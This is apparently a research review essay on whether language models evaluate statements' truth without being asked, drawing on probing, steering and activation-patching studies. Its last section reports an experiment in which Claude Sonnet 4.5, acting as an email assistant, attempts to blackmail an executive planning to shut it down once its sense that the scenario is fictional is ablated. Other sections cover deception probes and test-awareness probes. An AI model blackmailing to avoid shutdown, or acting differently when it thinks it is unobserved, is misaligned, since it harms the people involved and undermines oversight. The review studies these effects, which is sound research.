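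Haller and colleagues conclude that models rely on superficial resemblance to their training text to determine truth. The drop in AUROC alone doesn't establish this. Typing errors make a sentence harder to understand, and a model that fails to identify "Paris" can't look up its country. A probe that relied only on how typical the wording is would probably do worse too, because the errors also blur the difference between likely and unlikely endings. Translation is more informative because it lowered the AUROC more than the other changes did without making the text more improbable. Improbability therefore can't explain that drop, but translation errors might, since the program sometimes had to translate names and technical terms without context.

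Haller and colleagues also gave the models six worked examples and then asked them whether each statement was true. The models' answers deteriorated faster than the probes did. So the weakness also appears when models are asked to evaluate a statement, and when a probe fails on a garbled sentence, that doesn't show the model would have evaluated the sentence if asked.

### Invented towns and facts the model doesn't know

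So far every statement has been true or false. Statements that a model can't check would test the Spinozan prediction that the model represents them in the same way as true ones.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, wrote statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They labelled these "neither" and mixed them with true and false statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Ordinary probes have no third category, so a probe with one direction has to score the Staakess statement somewhere between true and false, and it often does so with high confidence. Such probes even gave confident scores at words like "the" and "city", before the sentence had claimed anything. A confident score therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has evaluated a claim.

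Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained three probes, one each for "true", "false" and "neither", and combined their scores. The method examines every token, not only the last, and learns which ones are informative. It also reports a set of labels guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, so an uncertain case can be labeled "true or neither". Across 16 models, the signal for "neither" was distinct from the other two, and the directions for true and false were not simply opposites.

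This counts against the Spinozan prediction, at least in its simplest form, because the probes distinguish an untested claim about Staakess from a true one at the layers where they work best. A Spinozan could reply that the model accepts the claim in an earlier layer and marks it as doubtful later. Testing that would require probes at every layer. The third signal may reflect unfamiliar names instead of suspended judgement, since all the "neither" statements contain names that the model has never encountered.

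*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this by adding fictional statements, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. These are also neither true nor false of the real world, but their subjects probably appear in the model's training data. The invented names had nearly the same distribution of letter pairs as the real ones, so odd spelling is unlikely to fully explain any difference.

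Dies and colleagues trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one kind of "neither" statement as true, retrained the probe on the same activations and counted how many of its verdicts changed. Relabelling invented statements changed up to 40% of verdicts (in the set about word meanings), while relabelling fictional ones changed at most 8.2%. They take this to mean that familiarity matters more than the form of a sentence, because the model groups fictional claims coherently but not invented ones.

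The 40% may overstate how unstable the model's representation of truth is, because only the labels changed and the model's activations stayed the same. A large shift is also unsurprising in the set about word meanings, which had 3,500 invented statements and only 2,469 true ones, so most of its "true" examples after the relabelling were nonsense. The result still shows that the direction a researcher finds depends heavily on what the researcher counts as true, which is a problem for anyone who wants to treat that direction as the model's own standard.

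Real facts that a model hasn't learned raise a similar issue. Vicidomini used 45 pairs of common facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B could reproduce and 250 pairs from a harder collection called CounterFact. To estimate how much of the harder set the model knew, Vicidomini gave it the openings of 200 statements, and its most likely continuation contained the right answer for 32% of them.

| Statements | Single direction, AUROC | Full linear probe, AUROC |
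|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact mixed with common misconceptions | 0.638 | 0.841 |

Vicidomini concludes that the signal is weaker, and spreads over more directions, when the model doesn't know the facts. A simple calculation supports the first part. Suppose a model separates true from false perfectly for a share *k* of facts, and gives all statements about the other facts the same middling score. A true and a false statement chosen at random are then indistinguishable only if both concern unknown facts, which happens with probability (1 − *k*)². The AUROC is therefore

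1 − (1 − *k*)²/2.

With *k* = 0.32, this gives 0.77, close to the 0.79 that Vicidomini measured for the single direction. *k* would have to be 0.46 to give the full probe's 0.854, which is possible because a model may encode a fact and still continue the sentence differently.

The evidence for the second part is weaker. The gap between the single direction and the full probe grew only from 0.051 to 0.062, and the two collections differ in size and subject as well as familiarity. The much larger gap in the mixed set has more to do with variety, because one direction has to work for quite different kinds of statement.

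Vicidomini counted a fact as known if the right answer appeared in the model's most likely continuation, so the known facts are also the ones with typical wording. For affirmative sentences, we would therefore expect the same decline whether the model is tracking truth or typical wording. The result on negated facts, where the general direction still reached 0.954, is better evidence that the model is tracking truth.

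### From single sentences to ordinary reading

An isolated sentence about a city's location looks like a quiz item, and a model could respond to it as one even without a question. The signal should also appear for other kinds of claims and in longer texts if it is to support the broader conclusion that models evaluate truth by default.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes in Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of claim: statements true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction or by ordinary moral standards. Probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of claim they were trained on and generally transferred well to the other four. On answers the model had changed to agree with a user, their AUROC was about 0.55, little better than chance.

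They also did little better than chance when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In this test, Ying and colleagues counted false statements as the honest ones, because the user expected falsehoods. A probe that followed literal truth should have scored near 0, and one that followed the user's expectation near 1. A score of about 0.55 suggests the probe followed neither.

A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on each of them. Ying and colleagues therefore propose that models contain truth directions ranging from those shared by all kinds of claim to those specific to one. This would explain why earlier researchers found both good and bad transfer. It also explains how two probes can agree on nearly every statement while their directions look unrelated. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, the activations varied along fewer than 100, so most of the difference between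 two directions had no effect on how the probes classified statements. When Ying and colleagues compared directions only along the dimensions where the activations varied, similarity predicted transfer almost perfectly (an *R*² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine).

The fictional statements complicate the idea that these probes detect truth about the world. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true only in a novel, yet probes trained on such statements transferred to science facts, and vice versa. True statements of both kinds agree with what the model has learned about their subject. That resembles validation by human readers. The transfer is compatible with the separate grouping that Dies and colleagues found, since a model could represent both that a claim concerns fiction and that it matches the fiction.

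However, Ying and colleagues measured activations over the assistant's side of a conversation, so the model processed each statement as its own output. These experiments therefore don't test a model that is only reading.

The evidence is weaker for longer texts. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements or short conversations transferred very poorly to longer conversations in which the lie came before the end. Ending the conversation with a fixed phrase that asked the model to think about truth and lies improved the results considerably. Because of causal attention, the phrase can only have affected activations after the lie. The model may have evaluated the lie when it read it and carried the result forward only when the phrase made it relevant, or it may have started evaluating the lie only when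 it reached the phrase. A probe at the lie's own tokens could distinguish these explanations, which a probe at the end of the conversation can't do.

Bare-statement probes therefore give good evidence of default evaluation for a narrow class of text. When a short, clearly worded statement concerns a fact the model has learned, the activations at the end of the statement usually reflect whether it is true, even if it contains "not" and the prompt contains no question. We can infer little from this about whether a model evaluates a false premise in the middle of a report, where the wording may be less direct and the model has other things to compute. The evidence also can't show whether anything later in the model uses the result.

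## What changes inside the model when it is asked to judge?

Asking a model to judge a statement could make it work out whether the statement is true when it otherwise wouldn't. Or the model could work this out anyway, and the request could just bring the result to where the model prepares its answer. A probe may find a new truth direction in either case, so finding one doesn't show which happened. A better test is whether a request ever makes truth decodable in statements where a probe couldn't find it before.

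Poulis and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far. They gave nine kinds of statement to four models trained to follow instructions: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Each statement appeared once on its own and once between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For each kind of statement and each prompt, they trained a separate probe at every layer on 70% of the statements and tested it on the rest. The table shows how well the probes separated true from false statements in Llama 3.1 8B, measured by AUROC.

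| Task | Example | Bare statement | With a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, a negated fact, or two facts joined with "and" | The city of Boston is not in Australia. | Nearly perfect by the middle layers | Nearly perfect by the middle layers |
| Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Munich, Dortmund. | About 1.0 | Signal appears in later layers |
| Count over five cities | As above, with a list of five | About 0.75 to 0.8 | Weaker |
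| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece | True and false largely overlap | Weaker |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Signal appears abruptly at one layer | Signal builds gradually and peaks in the last layers |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Signal appears abruptly at one layer | Signal builds gradually and peaks in the last layers |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Weaker than for one operation | Weaker still |

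In these tasks, asking the model to judge a statement never clearly helped a probe find truth that it couldn't find from the bare statement. The probe had no room to improve on the simple facts, and on the harder tasks, where it did, the request made true and false statements harder to separate.

### Truth appears at different depths

What a probe detects depends on the layer as much as on the task. Probes from early layers score false negated statements above true ones, and no single direction works for both plain and negated statements until the middle layers. The truth of sums becomes detectable in even later layers.

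Earlier researchers often probed a single layer, the one where the distance between the average true and average false activations was largest relative to the spread within each group. Poulis and colleagues found that this ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks. A researcher who compared the two prompts at one middle layer could therefore conclude that the truth signal was lost when it was only delayed. For a simple sum, the bare statement might already have a clear truth signal at that layer, while the signal after a request to judge it was still building.

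### Counting and multi-step sums

Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list to find out where counting breaks down. Nearly all of the drop came with the third city. They suggest that a model can handle two cities by just checking whether both belong to the country, but has to count when there are three. A probe trained on the two-city task had an AUROC of only about 0.6 on the five-city task, and one trained on sums with two operations reached about 0.65 on sums with three.

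Poulis and colleagues got the figure of 0.75 to 0.8 from probes that they both trained and tested on the five-city task. The figure therefore doesn't reflect poor transfer, which could just mean that the truth of harder statements lies along another direction. Either the model has not reliably worked out the count, or it stores the result in a form that a linear probe can't read.

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason why asking doesn't help with arithmetic. The researchers gave four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, short word problems whose solutions contained errors such as "5 + 8 = 16". They asked whether the solutions were valid and traced which parts of each network determined the verdict. Attention components in the middle layers compared the numbers in the text with one another, but the models worked out the sum mainly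 in higher layers, so the check ran before the result it needed was ready. Adding activations from higher layers back into lower ones made the models much better at detecting errors.

So asking a model to judge can start a check without giving it anything reliable to check against. This timing problem doesn't always prevent accurate judgment, though. Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, judged about 99% of the test pairs correctly, compared with about 60% for the general model of the same size.

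These probes read the activations before the model has written a word, so they could not have detected an evaluation made during writing. If someone asks about a list of five cities, a model that reasons in writing can go through them one by one and keep count in the text. The request would then lead to an evaluation that the model had not made while reading. The results from Poulis and colleagues apply to what a small model can work out in a single pass over the prompt.

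### Why a new direction need not carry new information

At most layers, the truth directions for bare statements and for statements with a request had low cosine similarity. Probes trained on bare statements also lost accuracy when Poulis and colleagues applied them to the same task with a request. For sums, the loss was greatest at the layers where the truth of a bare sum first appears and shrank in later layers. For single facts and their negations, accuracy dipped at a few layers and then recovered.

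It is tempting to conclude that the model encodes a different judgement when someone asks for one. But suppose that the request changes every activation *h* to *Mh* + *b*, where the matrix *M* can rotate, stretch and mix the dimensions and *b* shifts all the activations together. A probe *w* trained on the new activations gives the score

*w*·(*Mh* + *b*) = (*M*ᵀ*w*)·*h* + *w*·*b*.

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the old activations, with direction *M*ᵀ*w*. So if a linear probe can read something after such a change, another linear probe could have read it before. The two directions may be at right angles even though the request has added no information about truth.

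Instructions seem to change how a model represents the same input. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same texts or images with different instructions. They gave Llama 3 8B, for example, 1,920 short stories with a question about either the topic or the emotion. The instruction had a tiny effect on activations in early layers and a steadily larger one in later layers, where stories with the same emotion clustered together if the question was about emotion. A shift, a rotation and a uniform stretch accounted for much of the change. Recovering nearly all of the new clustering required a map of the form *Mh* + *b*, where *h* is an activation, which can also enlarge some differences and shrink others.

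A request can therefore make a property more prominent without creating it. Cheng and Kriegeskorte didn't test truth, however, and they compared one question with another rather than with no question. Their maps also left some of the change unexplained, and that part could include new information.

The same reasoning explains why an old probe sometimes keeps working even when its direction has a low cosine with the new truth direction. Suppose that true and false statements differ by six standard deviations along the new direction, and that the noise is equal in all directions. If the cosine is *c*, the old probe has an AUROC of Φ(6*c*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 0.90 at a cosine of 0.3 and 0.66 at 0.1, although a new probe would be almost perfect. After a large change of direction, an old probe can therefore still work on statements whose truth the model separates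 widely, such as plain facts, but not on statements with a weaker signal.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of truth probes in models told to deceive, recommends scoring one fixed direction under every condition and reporting the result beside those of newly trained probes. Poulis and colleagues report both. In the simple factual tasks, the new probes work under either prompt, so the fixed probes do worse because the model changes how it encodes truth. In the harder tasks, the new probes also do worse, and a change of direction can't explain that.

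### The word "Answer"

Besides the request itself, the two main prompts differ in where the probe reads the activations. It reads them at the full stop for a bare statement, but when the prompt includes a request, it reads them at the colon after "Answer", a later position that the model uses to prepare its reply.

In one control, Poulis and colleagues replaced the colon with a full stop. This hardly changed the direction, so the punctuation isn't responsible. In another, they kept the question "Is the following correct?" but removed "Answer", so that the probe was again at the end of the statement. The resulting direction was closely aligned with the one for bare statements.

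This control is more informative about default evaluation than the main comparison. The question came before the statement and could affect how the model processed every token of it, yet it had little effect on the direction that encoded truth at the end of the statement. The model seems to represent truth in much the same way whether or not the prompt has asked for a verdict, and the large change comes later, when it is about to answer. However, two directions can be aligned while one separates true from false more strongly, so asking for a verdict might still strengthen that separation. The control also used only one wording of the question.

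Two more controls kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with "Read the following sentence." or the meaningless "Green table running bright." In most layers, both openings moved the truth direction away from the one found for bare statements, but less than asking for a verdict did. Probes could still tell true statements from false ones with either opening, whereas the people tested by Wiswede and colleagues showed no sign of evaluating truth when their task was only to compare sentences.

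Only the request for a verdict changed how well probes transferred between tasks. With this request, probes trained on sums went from doing poorly on facts to being almost perfect on the three simple factual tasks. In the Gemma models, it mainly improved probes trained on the counting tasks and applied to simple facts. Probes did not work on the harder factual tasks, whatever the request.

One explanation is that sums and facts both call for a "yes" or a "no" when the model is asked whether a statement is correct, so a probe placed just before the reply may be detecting the answer the model is about to give. The signal doesn't seem to depend on a particular word, since a request for "TRUE or FALSE" gave a similar direction to the other prompts. So did "Are you able to evaluate the truthfulness of the following statement?", although the literal answer to that question is yes whether the statement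 is true or false.

The later position could also explain the delay. Laubrock describes how information about a text reaches the answer through the positions after it. If the model works out a sum at the end of the statement in one layer, the result can't reach the colon until the next layer at the earliest. If the result appears near the top of the network, few layers remain for this transfer, so the signal at the colon could be weak even if the model had evaluated the statement just as well. To check, researchers could compare probe accuracy on the harder statements at their full stops, with and without an opening question.

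### How far wording can determine a direction

Poulis and colleagues found similar truth directions when they worded their requests differently, but other probes depend heavily on wording. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers build such a probe by subtracting the average activation for prompts that look like ordinary use from the average for prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, put the same task text inside each, and formed all 36 pairs. The experiment covered ten models in four families.

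Two directions built from the same pair of wordings but different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, or an angle of about 68°. Some of those pairs share a wording, which inflates the average. Noël attributes 27% of the variance in the directions to what all the wordings share, which implies a cosine of about 0.27, or 74°, for two directions with no wording in common.

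The wording also changed the conclusions about models. Noël compared the same announcement of a test with three descriptions of ordinary use. The correlation between a model's size and its score was +0.94 with one description, −0.02 with another and −0.82 with the third. Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models tested accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. The exact numbers changed in two other model families, but differences between models still accounted for a small share. Noël estimates that researchers would need about nine wordings to rank models reliably, even if the models differ as much as published scores suggest.

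Noël notes that researchers build truth directions with the same kind of subtraction. But in a probe for evaluation awareness, the two groups of prompts differ in wording, so the subtraction preserves the wording's effects. A truth probe uses the same request with both true and false statements, so the subtraction cancels the request's general effect on the activations and leaves only effects that differ between true and false statements. Truth directions should therefore be less sensitive to wording than Noël's, and the similar results for different requests fit this. Noël's study is a reason to test many wordings, but it doesn't show that truth directions are equally unstable.

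Results from deception probes support Noël's side of this divide. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes to tell whether a model had been given an honest or a deceptive instruction. The model's reply was the same factual sentence either way, and the researchers excluded its last five tokens so that the probes couldn't rely on whether it was true. In Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes detected deception elsewhere, while the layer explained 2.7% and the set of facts 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. Sensitivity to wording is therefore not limited to small models, at least when the probe's task is to recognise an instruction.

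Truth directions may also change when the prompt adds information but the request stays the same. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, asked four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute claims, with and without a relevant passage such as a fact-check or a film synopsis. For each claim, they subtracted the activations before a false reply from those before a true one. In early layers, the vectors obtained with the passage were nearly perpendicular to those obtained without it. The two moved much closer together in the middle layers but never coincided, and they differed more when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training.

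This suggests that a request is one of many things that can rotate a truth direction. However, for any single claim, the true reply either always supports it or always refutes it. The angle between the two vectors would be the same if the activations encoded only whether the model was about to support or refute the claim, so the angle isn't a pure measure of change in how the model represents truth.

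### Larger models

Poulis and colleagues tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters, but truth can also be decoded from bare statements in larger models. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a direction to bare statements in Qwen3-32B. Without refitting, the same direction separated new true statements from new false ones in 15 models based on Qwen3-32B, with AUROCs between 0.94 and 1.00.

A probe can also keep working when the format changes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* trained probes on plain text and applied them to statements in a chat format. The AUROC was 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B, close to the roughly 0.98 that probes reached on plain text. But a chat format doesn't by itself ask the model to judge a statement, so these results don't repeat Poulis and colleagues' comparison.

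An instruction may change which statements a model represents as true, as well as the direction that encodes truth. *Believe It or Not* (2025) gave models false facts, either in the prompt or through further training, and used truth probes to measure how far the models represented them as true. Telling a model to scrutinise its beliefs weakened its apparent belief in the facts from the prompt more than in those from training. But the model was also told that its training had included false facts, so its belief may have weakened because of this new evidence rather than a closer check.

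Research on models' own deception gives another reason not to use requested behaviour as a stand-in for spontaneous behaviour. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly. But probes trained on instructed cases to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty did no better than chance on spontaneous ones. Removing the general difference between the two settings made their deception directions more similar. If truth probes behave similarly, a probe trained on prompts that ask for a judgement could miss evaluation that happens without a request, even if a probe trained on bare statements worked in both cases.

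### When a model checks a claim instead of answering the question

Outputs can also show whether a model evaluates a claim when the question is about something else. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested ten models of up to 70 billion parameters with prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. When X was false, the models confirmed the user's belief in only 48.3% of cases for "believe" and three similar expressions.

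Nguyen and Salim then varied the instructions. Accuracy on false claims fell to 37.2% when the models were told to check the claim and rose to 80.7% when they were told not to. With no instruction, the models behaved much more as they did when told to check than when told not to.

The pattern reversed when the user expressed doubt, so a general reluctance to say yes doesn't explain it. After "I seriously doubt that X", the models were less accurate about the user's attitude when X was true (54.4%) than when it was false (69.1%). We would expect this if they were mixing up the user's attitude with their own verdict on the claim. Forbidding them to check the claim raised accuracy for true claims to 78.1%.

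The models' written reasoning also suggests that checking a claim leads to errors. In 42.9% of sampled passages, the model mainly checked the claim. When the claim was false, those passages led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the other passages. As Nguyen and Salim note, some prompts may independently encourage both checking and wrong answers, so the instructions are better evidence that checking causes the errors.

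This resembles the epistemic Stroop effect, in which the truth of a sentence interferes with an unrelated answer. But "Do I believe that X?" is very close to "Is X true?", a question that models encounter far more often, so some of the models may have misread the prompt as asking whether X is true. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models readily check claims without being asked, but weaker evidence that they would check a sentence that no question mentions.

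## Does the model use the truth information it carries?

A probe can find truth information in the activations that no later layer of the model draws on.

In a gambling experiment from *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) described earlier wins or losses to Gemma 3 4B as either settled or still only on paper, then asked it how much to bet next. A direction in layer 18 separated the two kinds of prompt, including new prompts written by another model. But pushing the activations along this direction barely changed the bets. The median change was zero at every strength, and pushes in opposite directions both raised the average bet slightly. Walsh and Barkett pushed at only one layer and one position, so the model may still use the information elsewhere. Still, the experiment shows that a direction can distinguish two kinds of prompt and have little influence on the behaviour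 one would expect it to guide.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Researchers test whether a model uses truth information by changing its activations while it runs. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction *w*, so an activation *h* becomes *h* + *aw*. In ablation, they remove the activation's component along *w*, which gives *h* − (*h*·*w*)*w* when *w* has length one. In activation patching, they replace *h* with the activation from another run, such as one on a different sentence or in a different version of the model.

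A change in the output is evidence of use, but each method can mislead. Steering can produce activations that ordinary text never produces, or change the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. For this reason, researchers compare its effect with that of random directions. Ablating information in one place can have no effect because the model also stores it somewhere else. Patching uses activations that the model produced, but it can combine activations from two runs in a way that neither run would. Laubrock found that some mixtures of two versions of a model judged texts better or worse than either version did.

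### Why a wrong answer need not be a lie

Probes are often more accurate than the model's own answers, and some researchers have compared this gap to deception. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined it in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In their illustration, a model asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 70%, while the probe gives that answer only a 10% chance of being correct. They distinguish three kinds of disagreement:

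- **Confabulation:** the model is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure.
- **"Deception":** the model is confidently wrong, and the probe is confidently right.
- **Heterogeneity:** the model does better on some questions and the probe on others.

Only "deception" looks like lying, and it was common on just one of the three datasets. On that dataset, the probes also made many errors, and both models' answers were barely better than guessing. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt format for each dataset and suspect that better prompts would have changed the result.

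They also found that combining the probe's probabilities with the model's own beat the probe alone in four of six cases. For GPT-J on science questions, the model's answers were 84.1% accurate, the probe 88.6% and the combination 90.5%. The model's answers seem to draw partly on information the probe did not pick up, since they would have added nothing if they only obscured what the probe could read.

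The comparison also favours the probe, which learns from many labelled examples, while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, the model beat the probe on two of the three datasets. Even a confident contradiction between the probe and the model's answer doesn't show that the model lied, because lying involves intending to affect what someone else believes. It shows only that, in getting from its activations to its answer, the model didn't use the information as the probe did.

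### Negated statements before and after fine-tuning

Laubrock studied that route by comparing base models with the assistants developers made from them. The test sentences included 748 pairs of negated statements about cities, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" (Bokaro is in India). The models had to answer "True" or "False".

The table gives *d*′, a score Laubrock calculates from the AUROC. A score of 0 means guessing, and a negative score means the model leaned more towards "True" on false statements than on true ones. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to AUROCs of about 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98, and the highest possible score here is 4.54.

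| Model | Probe on base model | Base model's answers | Final model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The probes were perfect on all six base models, but four of the models gave much less accurate answers. The Gemma base models gave most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False", so their scores are less certain. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the improvement in answers came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example conversations.

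Apertus's negative *d*′ means it tended to rank false statements above true ones. A preference for one answer can't explain this. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" almost every time, but *d*′ depends only on how a model ranks the statements, and a constant lean towards "False" doesn't change the ranking.

On a set of varied affirmative facts, training raised the score of OLMo 2's answers only from 1.79 to 1.84, while the probe on the base model scored 2.15. Even before training, the answers reflected most of the truth information the probe could find, and the model's knowledge was the main limit.

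Laubrock attributes the failure on negated statements to readout, the step that turns represented information into an answer. Another of Laubrock's experiments shows that training can change this step while changing little else. About 2,000 labelled examples taught OLMo 2 to distinguish human-written from AI-written news almost perfectly, yet probes on the text's tokens still transferred between the original and retrained models with almost no loss.

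However, the perfect probe scores don't show that the models had worked out whether the sentences were true. Every sentence in this set contains "not", so a sentence is true exactly when the city and country don't match. A probe trained and tested on these sentences can succeed by detecting the mismatch, even if the model has never combined it with the negation. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus are the two models in which a probe trained on plain sentences followed the match and ignored the negation. After fine-tuning, a new probe trained in the same way ranked the negated sentences correctly, with scores of 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 3.05 in Apertus. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught these models to combine the match with the negation, as well as to use the result.

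Laubrock also fitted the truth probes at the last token of prompts that asked for a verdict, so the probes wouldn't show default evaluation even if they tracked truth. The patching experiments are more informative about default evaluation.

### One patching experiment, step by step

In this experiment, Laubrock put the statement first and the question after it. The aim was to find out where in the prompt fine-tuning had made the difference between OLMo 2's poor answers and its good ones. For each statement, the procedure was as follows:

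1. Run the fine-tuned model on the whole prompt and save its activations after layer 12.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt, also up to layer 12.
3. At the statement's tokens, replace the base model's activations with the saved ones. Leave the question and the final "Answer:" as they are.
4. Let the base model finish with its own layers 13 to 32. The later tokens can now draw on the replaced activations through attention.
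5. Compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" at the last token.

Over 100 pairs of statements, the base model scored −0.36 and the fine-tuned model 2.99. The patched base model scored 2.14. The patch therefore transferred

(2.14 + 0.36)/(2.99 + 0.36) = 75%

of the improvement, although every layer above the patch belonged to the base model.

The question came after the statement, so it could not have affected the saved activations. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement while reading it, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new representation. This is the best evidence in Laubrock's study that the model does some of the computation for a verdict before it reads the question. But the patch copied everything at those tokens, so it may have carried either a finished verdict or only a clearer representation of the "not", which the model then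 combined with the mismatch at later tokens.

In Apertus, the same patch didn't improve the base model at any layer, and at layers 8 to 12 it made the answers worse. Replacing the activations after the statement transferred part of the improvement from layer 4 and all of it from layer 12. Fine-tuning seems to have mainly changed how the model uses the statement at later tokens.

Laubrock ran the same kind of patch in four models, placing the question before the statement. The table shows how much of the improvement each set of tokens transferred to the base model.

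| Model | Statement's tokens, at their peak | Tokens after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 82% at layer 12 of 32 | 97% at layer 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45% at layer 12 of 48 | 100% from layer 20 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 23% at layer 14 of 32 | 96% at layer 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19% at layer 11 of 34 | 97% at layer 20 |

By about the middle of each network, the improvement had reached the tokens after the statement. In earlier layers, the statement's own tokens contributed in all four models, though much more in OLMo 2 than in the others. The peak for Gemma 3 4B probably understates the role of the statement's tokens. When Laubrock copied the base model's activations at those tokens into the final version, nearly all of the improvement disappeared at layers 11 and 14.

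These figures show where the difference between two versions is located at a given layer, which may not be where the model computed it. By layer 16, the later tokens have already received information from the statement in every lower layer. Laubrock notes that swapping the statement's activations in all the lower layers at once would show whether the two locations are the same, but did not run that experiment.

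The answers may have improved because the fine-tuning data included requests to judge whether a statement was true or false. OLMo 2's data had 2,685 of these requests, and Laubrock estimates that Apertus's had about 2,300. They could have taught the models to judge a statement while reading it, to judge it when asked, or both. Laubrock didn't test whether the answers still improve without these examples in the data.

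### Information in a form the model can report

A model may hold the same information in several forms but be able to use only some of them in its answers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the form that models use to put information into words, working mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method estimates how a small change to an activation would affect what the model writes, now or later. For each layer, they take the derivative of the final-layer activations with respect to the activation at that layer, and average it over a thousand texts to get a matrix *J*. If *W* is the matrix that turns final-layer activations into a score for each token, the rows of *WJ* give one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation in the "spider" direction makes the model more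 likely, on average, to write "spider". At any point only about 25 of these directions are clearly active. Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the part of the activations that can be built from so few directions. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activations.

This small part has a large effect on some answers. When the model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the "spider" direction was active although the prompt never used the word. Swapping that direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6.

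Two experiments show how a question can change which information the model uses. In one, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The direction for "Spanish" had been active about as often in every task. The model was carrying the name of the language in a form it could report but didn't need for continuing the text.

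The other experiment used text with lines of roughly equal length. When the model continued the text, it broke lines in about the right place, but no number for the line length appeared in the J-space. When it had to state the length, numbers did appear there, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65 but did not change the line breaks. The model had evidently tracked line length all along, but converted it into a form it could report only when asked. A model could likewise evaluate a statement's truth in one form and convert the result only when someone asks for it.

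Neither experiment tested truth, but Gurnee and colleagues also found that the model makes some assessments without being asked. In one prompt, a user mentions having taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain is gone. Before the user asked for anything, "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" were active in the J-space. With an ordinary dose, "safe" was active instead. The base model showed neither reaction at that point, so training as an assistant seems to have made the assessment happen earlier.

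In an audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic. As it read them, words such as "fake", "false" and "fraud" dominated the J-space, and it left the results out of its reply. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that it did so because it recognised the fabrication. That is plausible, but they report no experiment that removed the recognition to see whether the reply changed.

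They did run such an experiment on a story in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and could blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space early in the prompt, though nobody had asked whether the story was real. When the researchers ablated the directions for 28 such tokens, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

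This is good evidence that a model can use an assessment it was never asked to make. However, the assessment was about whether a whole situation was real, not whether one sentence was true. The model also reasoned in writing before it acted, and the ablation covered that reasoning. The model may have made or strengthened the assessment there.

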